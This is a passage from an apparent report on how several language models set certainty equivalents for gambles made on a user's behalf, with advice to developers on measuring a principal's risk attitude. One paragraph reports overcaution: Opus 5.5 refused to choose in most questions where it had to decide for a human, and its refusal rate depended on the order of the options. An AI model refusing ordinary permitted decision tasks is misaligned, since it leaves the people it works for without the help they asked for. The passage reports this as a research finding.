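With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the gamble is worth about 7.5 tokens. Kimi and Opus 5 therefore chose roughly as a typical person might, at least if the 25 students behind those parameters were typical. GPT-5.6 would turn down a sure 8 tokens, which such a person would prefer to the gamble. But none of the models knew anything about the particular user. A risk-neutral principal would do better with GPT-5.6 than with Opus 5.

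Stating in the prompt that each token would bring the user $10 changed some of the models' guesses. Gemini's certainty equivalent fell by another 0.67 tokens, while Kimi's rose by 0.39. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 showed no reliable change.

Opus 5.5 refused to choose in 69% of the questions where it had to decide for a human and no money was involved. In the scenario about unreviewed decisions, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first, but only 1% when the sure option came first. Mikaelson and colleagues left Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis for this reason.

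A developer therefore shouldn't rely on the model to guess the principal's attitude to risk. The model could estimate the possible results and their probabilities, and a separate calculation could rank the options using the utilities and weights the agent has measured. The developer could then check the ranking against some of the principal's answers that the agent hadn't used to measure her attitude. A few of those answers should be about rare risks, where the two principals who value the coin toss at £42 would want different options.
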